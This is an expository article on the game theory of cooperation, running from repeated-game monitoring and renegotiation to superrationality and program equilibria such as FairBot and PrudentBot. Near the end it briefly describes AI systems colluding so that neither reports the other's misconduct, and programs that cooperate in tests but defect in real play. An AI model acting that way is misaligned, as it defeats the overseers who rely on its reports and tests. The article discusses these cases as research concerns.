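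The sucker's payoff, S, appears in this formula but not in the condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). That condition compares a player who always cooperates with one who defects on a cooperator, and neither ever receives S. A player who is unsure what the other will do may receive S in the first round, so its size affects whether cooperation is worth trying. If S fell from 0 to −4, the threshold in that condition would stay at 0.5, while the threshold given by this formula would rise from 0.6 to 0.78. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, criticised the standard models of collusion for leaving out this payoff. They found that over a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, every cooperative equilibrium is riskier than defection in this sense. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also derived a critical discount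 factor strictly above the usual one, using axioms about how players choose between equilibria.

The calculation depends on the choice of strategies. Replacing grim trigger with tit for tat would leave all four numbers in the table unchanged, but an opponent could also play other strategies, such as cooperating for a while and then defecting. Grim trigger is also the most favorable case for cooperation. As Vespa and colleagues note, it uses the harshest punishment available, and a player who uses it against a constant defector loses out in only one round. The true risk of trying to cooperate may therefore be higher than p* implies. The theory also gives no reason why 1/2 is the right belief to start from. A low p* is still informative because both players can calculate it. Each then knows that the other needs little assurance, which is a reason to expect cooperation. In laboratory experiments,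 people cooperate less when p* is high.

### Players who can talk after a defection

Grim trigger sustains cooperation by threatening a punishment that would hurt both players. Suppose that at δ = 0.9 Row defects once. Each player can then expect 10 more points if they carry out the threat, or 30 if they ignore the defection and resume cooperating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk would probably overlook it. But a player who expects to be forgiven has no reason not to defect, so the threat no longer sustains cooperation. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats because it only requires that neither player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, even if both would gain by abandoning it together.

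Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the play that follows one history is never better for both players than the play that follows another. Grim trigger fails, because both players prefer what follows steady cooperation to what follows a defection. Permanent defection passes trivially, since the same play follows every history.

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive a test of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma. A reviewer of Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) called the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Van Damme had shown in a 1986 discussion paper of the same name that patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational average payoffs by using punishments that benefit the player who carries them out.

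The trick is to make the offender do penance. After Row defects, Row cooperates for one round while Column defects, and then both return to cooperation. If Row refuses, the penance starts again. At δ = 0.9 the numbers work out as follows:

- Row expects 29.3 points from defecting and then doing penance, and 30 from never defecting.
- Once Row has defected, doing penance is worth 27 points, and refusing for one round before doing it is worth 25.3.
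- Column expects 32 points if the penance goes ahead and 30 if they resume cooperation immediately, so Column has no interest in letting Row off.

Because Row doesn't retaliate against Column's retaliation, the players also avoid the endless alternation that undermines tit for tat. One round of penance is enough when δ is at least 2/3, and two rounds are enough at δ = 0.6. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accept van Damme's correction and report that, with suitable punishments, renegotiation-proof cooperation is possible at exactly the discount factors at which cooperation is subgame-perfect. In the standard example, that range still begins at 1/2.

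This result depends on the fact that, in the prisoner's dilemma, one action by the offender both hurts the offender and benefits the victim. When two firms compete on price, however, an offender can slightly undercut the punisher and take the punisher's profit. Farrell and Maskin calculate that an agreement to share the full monopoly profit can then survive renegotiation only if each firm receives at least about 32 per cent of it.

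Farrell and Maskin also propose a stricter test, under which no history may lead to play that is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. With δ close to 1, permanent defection fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma because the penance equilibrium is better for both. Talking can therefore help cooperation as well as threaten it. But they assume negotiators who can easily reach any credible agreement that would benefit both. Such players would be unlikely to get stuck in permanent defection in the first place. The test does not explain how less able negotiators, or players who cannot talk, would get out of it.

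Other economists question whether players would forgive so readily. In work that Farrell and Maskin survey, de Marzo assumes that an agreement rests on a social norm and that any player can later insist on returning to it, so a deal to forgive holds only if everyone involved keeps benefiting from it. Asheim makes a similar assumption and finds that a player can agree to an offer of forgiveness, exploit the other player, and then call for the norm again without facing punishment. Pearce allows players to use a punishment that is bad for both, provided that every rival set of equilibria contains something at least as bad. Baliga and Evans (2000) show that if players are patient enough and can make large enough payments to each other, some equilibrium always passes Farrell and Maskin's stricter test.

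These theories differ on how far the past should bind players who could all gain by ignoring it. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that the view that bygones are bygones, taken to the extreme, would rule out all threats and therefore all cooperation. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes finding a satisfactory treatment of the problem as a longstanding challenge for economists.

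## Theory: hidden actions, errors and many players

Grim trigger, tit for tat and penance all require players to see each other's actions accurately before the next round begins. In practice, a defection may be discovered late or never, and bad luck can look like defection. Game theorists use "monitoring" to mean what players observe of each other's past actions, how accurately and how soon.

### Late detection

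Suppose that a defector collects the temptation payoff for L rounds before the other player notices and grim trigger takes effect. The defector gains 2 points in each of those rounds and loses 2 points in every later round. The gains are worth 2(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) today and the losses 2δᴸ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

If L is 1, this is the usual threshold of 1/2. If L is 5, δ must be at least 0.87, and if L is 10, at least 0.93. In these last two cases, the players must expect the game to last about 8 and 15 rounds respectively, roughly one and a half times the delay. With other payoffs, (T − R)/(T − P) replaces the 1/2.

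The term δᴸ is the weight a player gives today to the first round after detection. Shorter rounds therefore don't help if detection still takes the same number of months. If an AI developer secretly breaks an agreement, for example, its rivals might not find out until it releases a new system.

### A cartel that punishes when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but can't see what the others produce, so a low price could mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they go back to competing for a fixed period and then restrict output again.

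If the scheme works, no firm ever overproduces, so the firms all know that weak demand caused the low price that starts each price war. They still go through with it because no firm gains by holding back its output while the others compete. If they ignored low prices, each firm would have a reason to overproduce.

In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another, even though none of them has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars sustain the cartel, whereas economists had usually read them as signs that a cartel was failing.

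The same waste occurs in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that the players see only a public signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.7 if one defects. After a bad signal, both defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. Punishment must last at least three rounds to deter defection. With three rounds, each player expects about 26.1 points, compared with 30 under perfect monitoring and 10 if both always defect. They thus lose about a fifth of the gain from cooperating to undeserved punishment. If a single bad signal led to permanent defection, each would expect only 20.5 points.

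### When cooperation survives noise

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that patient players can avoid almost all of this waste if the public signal meets two conditions. As *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) explains, any deviation by a player must change the probabilities of the signals, and deviations by different players must change them in different ways. Sufficiently patient players can then come as close as they like to any feasible average payoffs that are better for everyone than the stage game's equilibrium.

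The second requirement matters because it lets the players punish one person instead of everybody. Green and Porter's firms can't do this, because they can't tell from a low price who might have overproduced. Suppose a bad signal pointed, even unreliably, to one of two players. That player could be punished by having to cooperate for a round while the other defects. Together they would earn 5 points in that round, compared with 6 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. A mistaken punishment would therefore reduce their combined payoff by 1 point a round instead of 4.

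The signals can be very noisy, but noisier signals require more patient players. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on the players' patience, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium.

### Private signals

Players who see the same public signal agree on when to punish. If each sees a different signal, one may start punishing while the other sees no reason to. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of games with private signals to this lack of common information.

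Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, give the example of two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes twice. In each round a trader can send good fruit, send bad fruit or stay out of the trade. Good fruit costs more to send and occasionally spoils on the way. Trading bad fruit and not trading are both equilibria of a single round, but the traders prefer trading bad fruit. They can therefore reward good fruit in the first round by trading again in the second, and punish bad fruit by not trading. This works if both traders can see what each received.

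Now suppose each trader sees only the fruit they receive. If both are certain to send good fruit in the first round, a trader who receives bad fruit must conclude that it spoiled on the way. The other trader probably received good fruit and expects to trade again, so the one who received bad fruit does better by trading than by punishing. But without the threat of punishment, neither has a reason to send good fruit. The scheme fails no matter how rarely fruit spoils, unless the two shipments tend to spoil together.

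Bhaskar and van Damme find that the traders can cooperate some of the time if each sometimes sends bad fruit deliberately. Bad fruit is then evidence of cheating, so punishing it makes sense. The traders lose some of the gains from cooperation this way, and the loss does not vanish as spoilage becomes rarer. They can get close to full cooperation if they can also base their actions on a random event that both observe. Telephoning to complain doesn't help, because the complaint would end the trade and hurt the person who made it.

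Communication is more useful in games without a known last round. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) proves that patient players who can communicate can sustain the payoffs that are better for everyone than the stage game's equilibrium, if their signals are informative enough. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski 2006) proves a folk theorem without communication when the private signals are almost public.

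The most general positive result is Sugaya's 2020 theorem, which Wolitzky reports extends the folk theorem to private signals in general. If every signal is possible after any actions, and the signals carry enough statistical information about who did what, sufficiently patient players can sustain nearly the full range of payoffs. But the strategies in the proof are so complicated that it is doubtful players would find them unaided.

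### Many players

In a group version of the game, each player earns the average payoff from playing the usual game against everyone else. If a share x of the other players cooperate, a cooperator earns 3x and a defector earns 1 + 4x. Defection is still dominant, but everyone earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect.

If everyone immediately sees every action, group size makes no difference. Grim trigger requires δ of at least 1/2 whether there are two players or a thousand. Wolitzky makes the same point about repeated games generally, but considers such monitoring unrealistic in a large group. In a group of 101, one defection lowers everyone else's payoff from 3 to 2.97. Players who see only the overall result can hardly tell whether anyone has defected, let alone who.

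A market price or the level of pollution in a lake gives a group about the same amount of information regardless of the group's size. As the group grows, each member has less effect on that signal and so less incentive to cooperate. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that when each player's actions are subject to independent noise, cooperation is impossible if the information available per player is much smaller than 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor.

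Punishing the whole group for one member's defection also hurts the members who cooperated, and in a large group accidental defections trigger the punishment too often. If each of 100 players has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by accident, somebody does so in 63 per cent of rounds. With two players the figure is 2 per cent. If the group tolerated a few defections, one more would rarely trigger the punishment, so each member could defect with little risk. Wolitzky reports that purely collective punishment works only if δ approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows.

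People in large groups often deal with one partner at a time. In theory, even strangers who don't recognise each other can cooperate if each one cooperates until somebody defects on them and then defects on everyone. One defection then spreads through the group and eventually harms whoever started it. However, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that cooperation among anonymous players becomes impossible in large groups if some of them may be "bad types" who never cooperate. Nobody knows how many bad types there are, so one more defector barely changes how the others behave, and a rational player can defect with almost no punishment.

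Splitting into smaller groups avoids this outcome but loses some gains from trade. Recognising partners isn't enough to sustain cooperation if any two players rarely meet, though Wolitzky finds that gossip about everyone else's reputation can supply the missing information. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, find that noise and temptation reduce welfare faster under community enforcement than in a fixed partnership, so community enforcement is better suited to low-stakes dealings.

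The damage done by a known outsider depends on the game. If one of the 101 players always defects, the others still earn 2.97 each by cooperating, far more than the 1 they would each get if they all defected. But when firms sell identical goods, one firm outside the cartel can undercut the rest and take their customers. An outsider can undo any agreement that benefits its members only if everyone complies.

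### Records and newcomers

Players who rarely meet the same partner twice can still reward and punish each other if they have access to records, such as the ratings on a trading website. With the usual payoffs, a record of each player's own actions is not enough to sustain cooperation, because a player who defects to punish a bad partner gets the same mark as one who exploits a good partner. Wolitzky cites a theorem that, in a very large population with such records, permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium (one in which any deviation makes a player worse off) whenever T − R exceeds P − S, as it does here (2 versus 1). Cooperation becomes possible if the record also includes what the player's past partners did.

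Records work less well if a defector can start again under a new name. Even without records, players can deter cheating by starting every new relationship with mutual defection. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a player who defects can leave immediately and find a new partner who knows nothing of the past. An established cooperator expects 30 points. If every new pair defects for one round before cooperating, a player who cheats and leaves once expects 30.2, so cheating is the better choice. If new pairs defect for two rounds, cheating yields only 28.6. However, honest newcomers must go through the same two rounds.

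### Contracts, deposits and inspection

A contract can change the game by penalizing defection. The table shows what happens if a lone defector faces a heavier penalty than each player does when both defect. This might happen if the authorities act mainly on complaints, since a player who has also defected is less likely to complain.

| Penalty if one defects | Penalty for each if both defect | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
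|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 6 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Cooperation is dominant |

Under the smaller penalties, a player should cooperate if they think the other is at least 20 per cent likely to cooperate. Under the larger penalties, they should cooperate even if they are certain the other will defect.

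With these payoffs, a flat fine on every defection never produces a stag hunt. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a fine between 1 and 2 makes defection unprofitable only against a defector, which turns the game into chicken. A fine above 2 makes cooperation dominant.

Deposits can achieve the same result without taking anything from the players as a group. Suppose each player leaves 2.5 points with a third party, who gives a defector's deposit to the other player. A lone defector ends up with 2.5 instead of 5, and the cooperator also gets 2.5. If both defect, they swap deposits and get 1 each. Cooperation is dominant, and if both cooperate, both get their deposits back.

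All these arrangements require someone to establish who defected. Bhaskar and van Damme's traders can't rely on a contract because no court could verify the quality of the fruit they sent. If inspectors catch one defection in ten, a flat fine must exceed 20 points to make cooperation dominant for players who care about average payoffs.

Inspection can also support cooperation without fines by improving the signals in a repeated game. Suppose an inspector detects each defection with probability q, never accuses a cooperator, and announces the result. If the players defect permanently after a detection, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/(1 + q). This threshold is 1/2 if the inspector catches every defection and 0.91 if the inspector catches one in ten.

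When players can't observe each other's actions, they can sometimes rely on a related signal that is easier to observe. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) consider cartels whose prices are secret but whose sales are public. Such a cartel can require each firm to pay the others in proportion to its sales, so a firm that gains sales by secretly cutting its price must also pay more.

Enforcers also need an incentive to punish. In the model in *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020), an enforcer benefits from the group's cooperation, but punishing defectors lowers the enforcer's own payoff. If the group responds to any defection with grim trigger, cooperation ends whatever the enforcer does, so the enforcer has no reason to punish anyone. The group does better if it resumes cooperation once the enforcer has punished the defector. If punishment is effective enough, the members can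 keep cooperating after one of them defects, and threaten to stop only if the enforcer fails to punish the defector.

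## Theory: players who can read, simulate or resemble each other

Repeated play, contracts and inspection deter defection by making defectors worse off afterwards. Two players who meet once and have nobody to enforce an agreement may still have a reason to cooperate if their choices are connected, because the argument for defecting assumes that the choices are independent. Their choices might be connected because the players think so alike that they tend to choose the same action, because they can see each other's intentions, or because they leave the choice to programs that can read each other's code.

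### Players who think alike

If two players are exact replicas who always choose the same action, either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so it seems that each should cooperate. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning to players who are not replicas but are equally rational. If the game looks the same to both and has a single rational answer, each can expect the other to reach it too, and should choose whatever is best when both choose it. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Superrational players cooperate in the standard game. In the variant where T is 7, they cooperate with probability 5/6, which earns both players more on average than certain cooperation.

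The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that the other player's choice matches a player's own with probability p, whichever action the player takes. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is at least as good when

p ≥ (T − S)/(T − S + R − P),

which is 5/7, or about 71 per cent, with the usual payoffs. At p = 0.9, a cooperator expects 2.7 points and a defector 1.4.

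This calculation works only if a player's own choice is evidence of what the other will do, and a record of matching choices is not enough to show that. Two players who each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, will match in 82 per cent of games. But a player who defects has the same 90 per cent chance of facing a cooperator as one who cooperates, and expects 4.6 points instead of 2.7.

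Philosophers have long disputed whether such evidence should count in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick made popular. A person can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner as the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a game in which a cooperator gives up a thousand dollars and ensures that the other player gets a million. Cooperating corresponds to taking only the opaque box, which contains a million if the other player has cooperated. With these payoffs, the threshold for p, the probability that both players make the same choice, is only 50.05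 per cent, because a thousand dollars is small compared with a million. Lewis concluded that Newcomb's problem is less far-fetched than it sounds, since people often face others who think somewhat as they do. The standard prisoner's dilemma table fits the comparison less neatly, because the gain from defecting there depends on what the other player does, whereas in this game it is always a thousand dollars. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, argue that the two puzzles differ significantly.

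Evidential decision theorists accept the calculation with p. Causal decision theorists object that nothing a player does can change what a replica does. They would use the same probability of cooperation for both actions, which makes defecting come out ahead, just as it does against a stranger. Evidential theorists reply that replicas who follow their advice get 3 each, while replicas who follow the causal advice get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that each cooperating replica would have got 5 by defecting alone, so the cooperators did well because of whom they were playing, not because they chose wisely. Lewis sided with the causal theorists and thought that a prisoner should defect however reliably the two prisoners' choices match.

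According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more formal versions of these arguments have clarified their assumptions, but the two sides still disagree. Resemblance alone therefore doesn't determine what two sophisticated players will do. Replicas who reason evidentially will cooperate, while those who reason causally will defect even though each knows exactly what the other will do.

### Intentions that others can see

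In his work on the foundations of morality, David Gauthier considered players whose intentions are visible to others. He recommended that they become constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. People are not completely transparent, but they often predict one another well enough to be at least "translucent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

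Constrained maximisers do better than defectors only if players can read each other well enough. Suppose that half of a population are constrained maximisers and the other half always defect. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability a, and a defector fools a constrained maximiser into cooperating with probability b. In all other encounters, both players defect. A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + a − b/2 points and a defector 1 + 2b, so constrained maximisers do better if a is more than 2.5 times b. The required ratio falls towards 2 as constrained maximisers become more common.

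Ken Binmore has objected that Gauthier relies on two doubtful assumptions: that people can commit themselves in advance to a way of playing, and that others can tell whether they have. Once the other player has responded to a player's cooperative intention by cooperating, that player gets 3 for carrying it out and 5 for abandoning it. If the players can't abandon their intentions, they have more options than cooperating and defecting, so they are no longer playing the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore makes a similar objection to the argument from replicas. If two players must choose the same action, the outcomes that tempt them to defect are impossible, so they are playing a different game.

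Binmore's objection leaves open what players should do if they can commit themselves. But commitments that depend on the other player's choice may not settle what happens. If one player intends to do the same as the other, and the other intends to do the opposite, they cannot both succeed. If both intend to imitate each other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which. To predict what such players would do, we have to specify how each one reaches a decision.

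### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action on the player's behalf. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had already studied the same setting. More recently, researchers have had language models write programs for such games.

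Submitting a program is a commitment, because the player can't change it after the other program has read it. It also removes the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists, because both theories count the effect a player's program has on what the other program does.

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz used such programs to prove a folk theorem for a single game. The players can achieve any average payoffs that independent choices can produce and that give each player at least what they can secure alone. For example, they can reproduce the lopsided arrangement from repeated play. If both submit the agreed programs, Column's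 cooperates and Row's defects with probability 3/5. Each program defects if the other isn't the agreed text, so neither player gains by changing theirs.

These equilibria are fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that slightly different versions of the program, written in different communities, will defect against each other. A single extra space would be enough to cause this. Programs that respond to what the other program does, rather than to its exact code, would avoid this problem.

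### Cooperation by proof

FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihály Bárász and colleagues published FairBot in 2014, drawing on unpublished work by Slepnev. Its proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can express statements about what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will.

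When FairBot meets its own copy, both programs cooperate. This result is harder to see, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

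The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a system of axioms can prove that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument for FairBot goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If this statement has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
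3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code alone, so the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof.
5. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues explain Löb's theorem, which can look circular, by constructing a sentence that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate." If the sentence does have a proof, the programs can use it to prove that they will cooperate, and because they are FairBots, they then do. This is what the sentence claims, so the argument is a proof of the sentence, and the programs cooperate. The self-reference lets the proof avoid an endless chain of "I can prove that you can prove".

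The original FairBot could not run on a real computer, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k characters still cooperates with its copy if k is large enough. But searching through possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues suggest that programs could start with proofs that are likely to work. Programs that first checked the known proof that FairBots cooperate would finish in a fraction of a second.

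FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a constant defector. To prove that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for a proof will fail. This can't be proved from the axioms of arithmetic alone, because if they were inconsistent, they would prove everything, including that a constant defector cooperates. For this proof, PrudentBot therefore also assumes that the axioms are consistent. With unlimited searches, it cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy.

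Critch and colleagues left open whether PrudentBot could work with limited searches. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, constructed a version with limited searches. They could not determine whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with FairBot, because that depends on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. PrudentBot has to prove that a search of a given length will fail, and that proof may be longer than PrudentBot's own limit.

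### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that simply did this to each other would never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

When two copies meet, each simulation ends the chain with probability ε and otherwise starts another. At ε = 0.1, the chain lasts ten runs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 3.

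The program must not cooperate unconditionally too often, or the other player could profit by defecting. Against a constant defector, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector expects

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is no more than 3 if ε is at most 1/2. But the other player could also submit a program that defects only occasionally. Suppose that it defects with a small probability d each time it runs. This gains 2 points with probability d. The ε-grounded FairBot, which makes its own separate simulation, then defects with probability (1 − ε)d, and when it does, the other player usually gets 0 instead of 3. For small d, the loss is at least as large as the gain when

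3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3.

If this condition holds, the player gains nothing further from a larger d. At ε = 0.4, a constant defector expects 2.6 points, but a player whose program defects one time in six expects about 3.02, slightly more than it would get by cooperating.

These limits match the two conditions for tit for tat, δ ≥ 1/2 and δ ≥ 2/3, because each simulation is like an earlier round of a repeated game and 1 − ε is like the discount factor δ. When T is 4 instead of 5, both limits on ε are 2/3.

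That is the limit in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), which uses T = 4. Oesterheld asks whether players who choose different cooperative programs will still cooperate with each other. FairBot and the ε-grounded version do. The ε-grounded version's code implies that it cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the ε-grounded version will. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem applies again. Both programs also cooperate with one by Critch and colleagues that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates, the other program will too.

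PrudentBot requires the other program to defect against a constant defector, but the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with one. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only that the other program defect against a constant defector with a high enough probability, where the required probability is at most 1 − ε. After this change, any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. The table shows what some of them earn with the usual payoffs when proofs can be any length.

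| | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates only with exact copies** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 3 | 1 − ε | 3 | 3 |

Oesterheld's result means two players can cooperate without agreeing on a program or even a general approach. The result doesn't fully carry over to programs with limited searches, as the uncertainty about the bounded PrudentBot shows.

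Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run the network. But the ε-grounded program doesn't work well with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, at ε = 0.1 each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end.

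Simulating only one other player, chosen at random, can leave a program unable to identify which player to punish. In a three-player example by Cooper and colleagues, two of the players can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. The third player can punish either of them by transferring 3 of that player's points to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If the third player's program simulates one of the others and finds that it defects, the simulated player may have been retaliating against the other, so the third player can't tell which of them defected first.

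Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game each program simulates. Every simulation covers an earlier round than the one before it, so the process must end, and a program can check the whole history to see who defected first. These programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others can hold them to. If the random numbers aren't shared, the programs can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example and achieve many outcomes that the ε-grounded program cannot. But Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem without shared random numbers.

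### When players see only part of each other

All these programs have full access to each other. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues considered a weaker kind of transparency, in which each program receives only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. A program might cooperate when the number is small and defect when it is large. If both players submit such a program, a player who switches to one that always defects makes the two programs less alike and risks defection in return.

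Suppose the measure detects a switch to constant defection with probability v and never raises a false alarm. The defector then expects v + 5(1 − v) points, so switching brings no gain if v is at least 1/2. Unlike the resemblance between replicas, this similarity gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate, because the choice of program affects the number the other program receives.

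Duclaux and colleagues analyse partial transparency more generally. In their model, each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the replacing player chooses. Duclaux and colleagues prove that pure program equilibria can then produce only the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Information about the other program therefore helps only if it reveals something about how that program will act.

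They also calculated how much information cooperation requires in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a choice of eight programs, including FairBot. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes. The programs cooperate if they are confident enough that the other program is one they would cooperate with. When the programs require 80 per cent confidence, all equilibria lead to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48. When they require 50 per cent, the threshold is 0.14 if the information concerns the programs' behaviour and 0.07 if it concerns their code. Programs that require certainty need full transparency to cooperate.

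Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds, and none did below them. How sharp the thresholds are depends on which programs the researchers included and what they assumed about the unsolved problem of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The researchers studied the question because cooperation between AI systems can be harmful. If developers ask one system to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation may mean that neither reports the other.

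### Bad equilibria and hidden code

Transparency makes cooperation possible without ruling out defection. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit the same program, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any level of transparency. With full transparency, the eight-program game has three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium in which the players choose at random among three programs and both cooperate with probability 11/18. Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that there are many more equilibria when players can submit any program, including some that favor one player over the other.

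The players must also be sure that the code they have read is the code that will run. A player who can display FairBot but secretly run a constant defector gets 5 from anyone who trusts the display. Testing the program beforehand only partly solves this problem. Duclaux and colleagues observe that tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game, since otherwise it could cooperate in the tests and defect in the game.

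Code can also be genuine but too tangled to analyse. FairBot defects on a cooperative program if it can't find a proof that the program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards players for making their cooperation easy to verify. But two well-meaning players can also defect because one of them wrote a confusing program.

Even simple, readable programs can produce outcomes their designers don't expect. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It seems friendlier than FairBot, since it cooperates by default and never exploits a cooperator. But with long enough searches, two copies of it defect on each other. If there is a proof that they will defect, they find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. With very short searches, the program can't prove that even a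 constant defector will defect, and so cooperates with it.

Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating when confident that the other will, before they open their internal workings to each other. Otherwise, two organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection may start to defect once they understand each other better. After adopting the policy, each could inspect the other's rules and staff, and both could sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would come true because both had adopted the policy, even though it would not be a contract. Critch and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, since Löb's theorem applies to formal proofs, and an organisation's confidence in another is much less precise.

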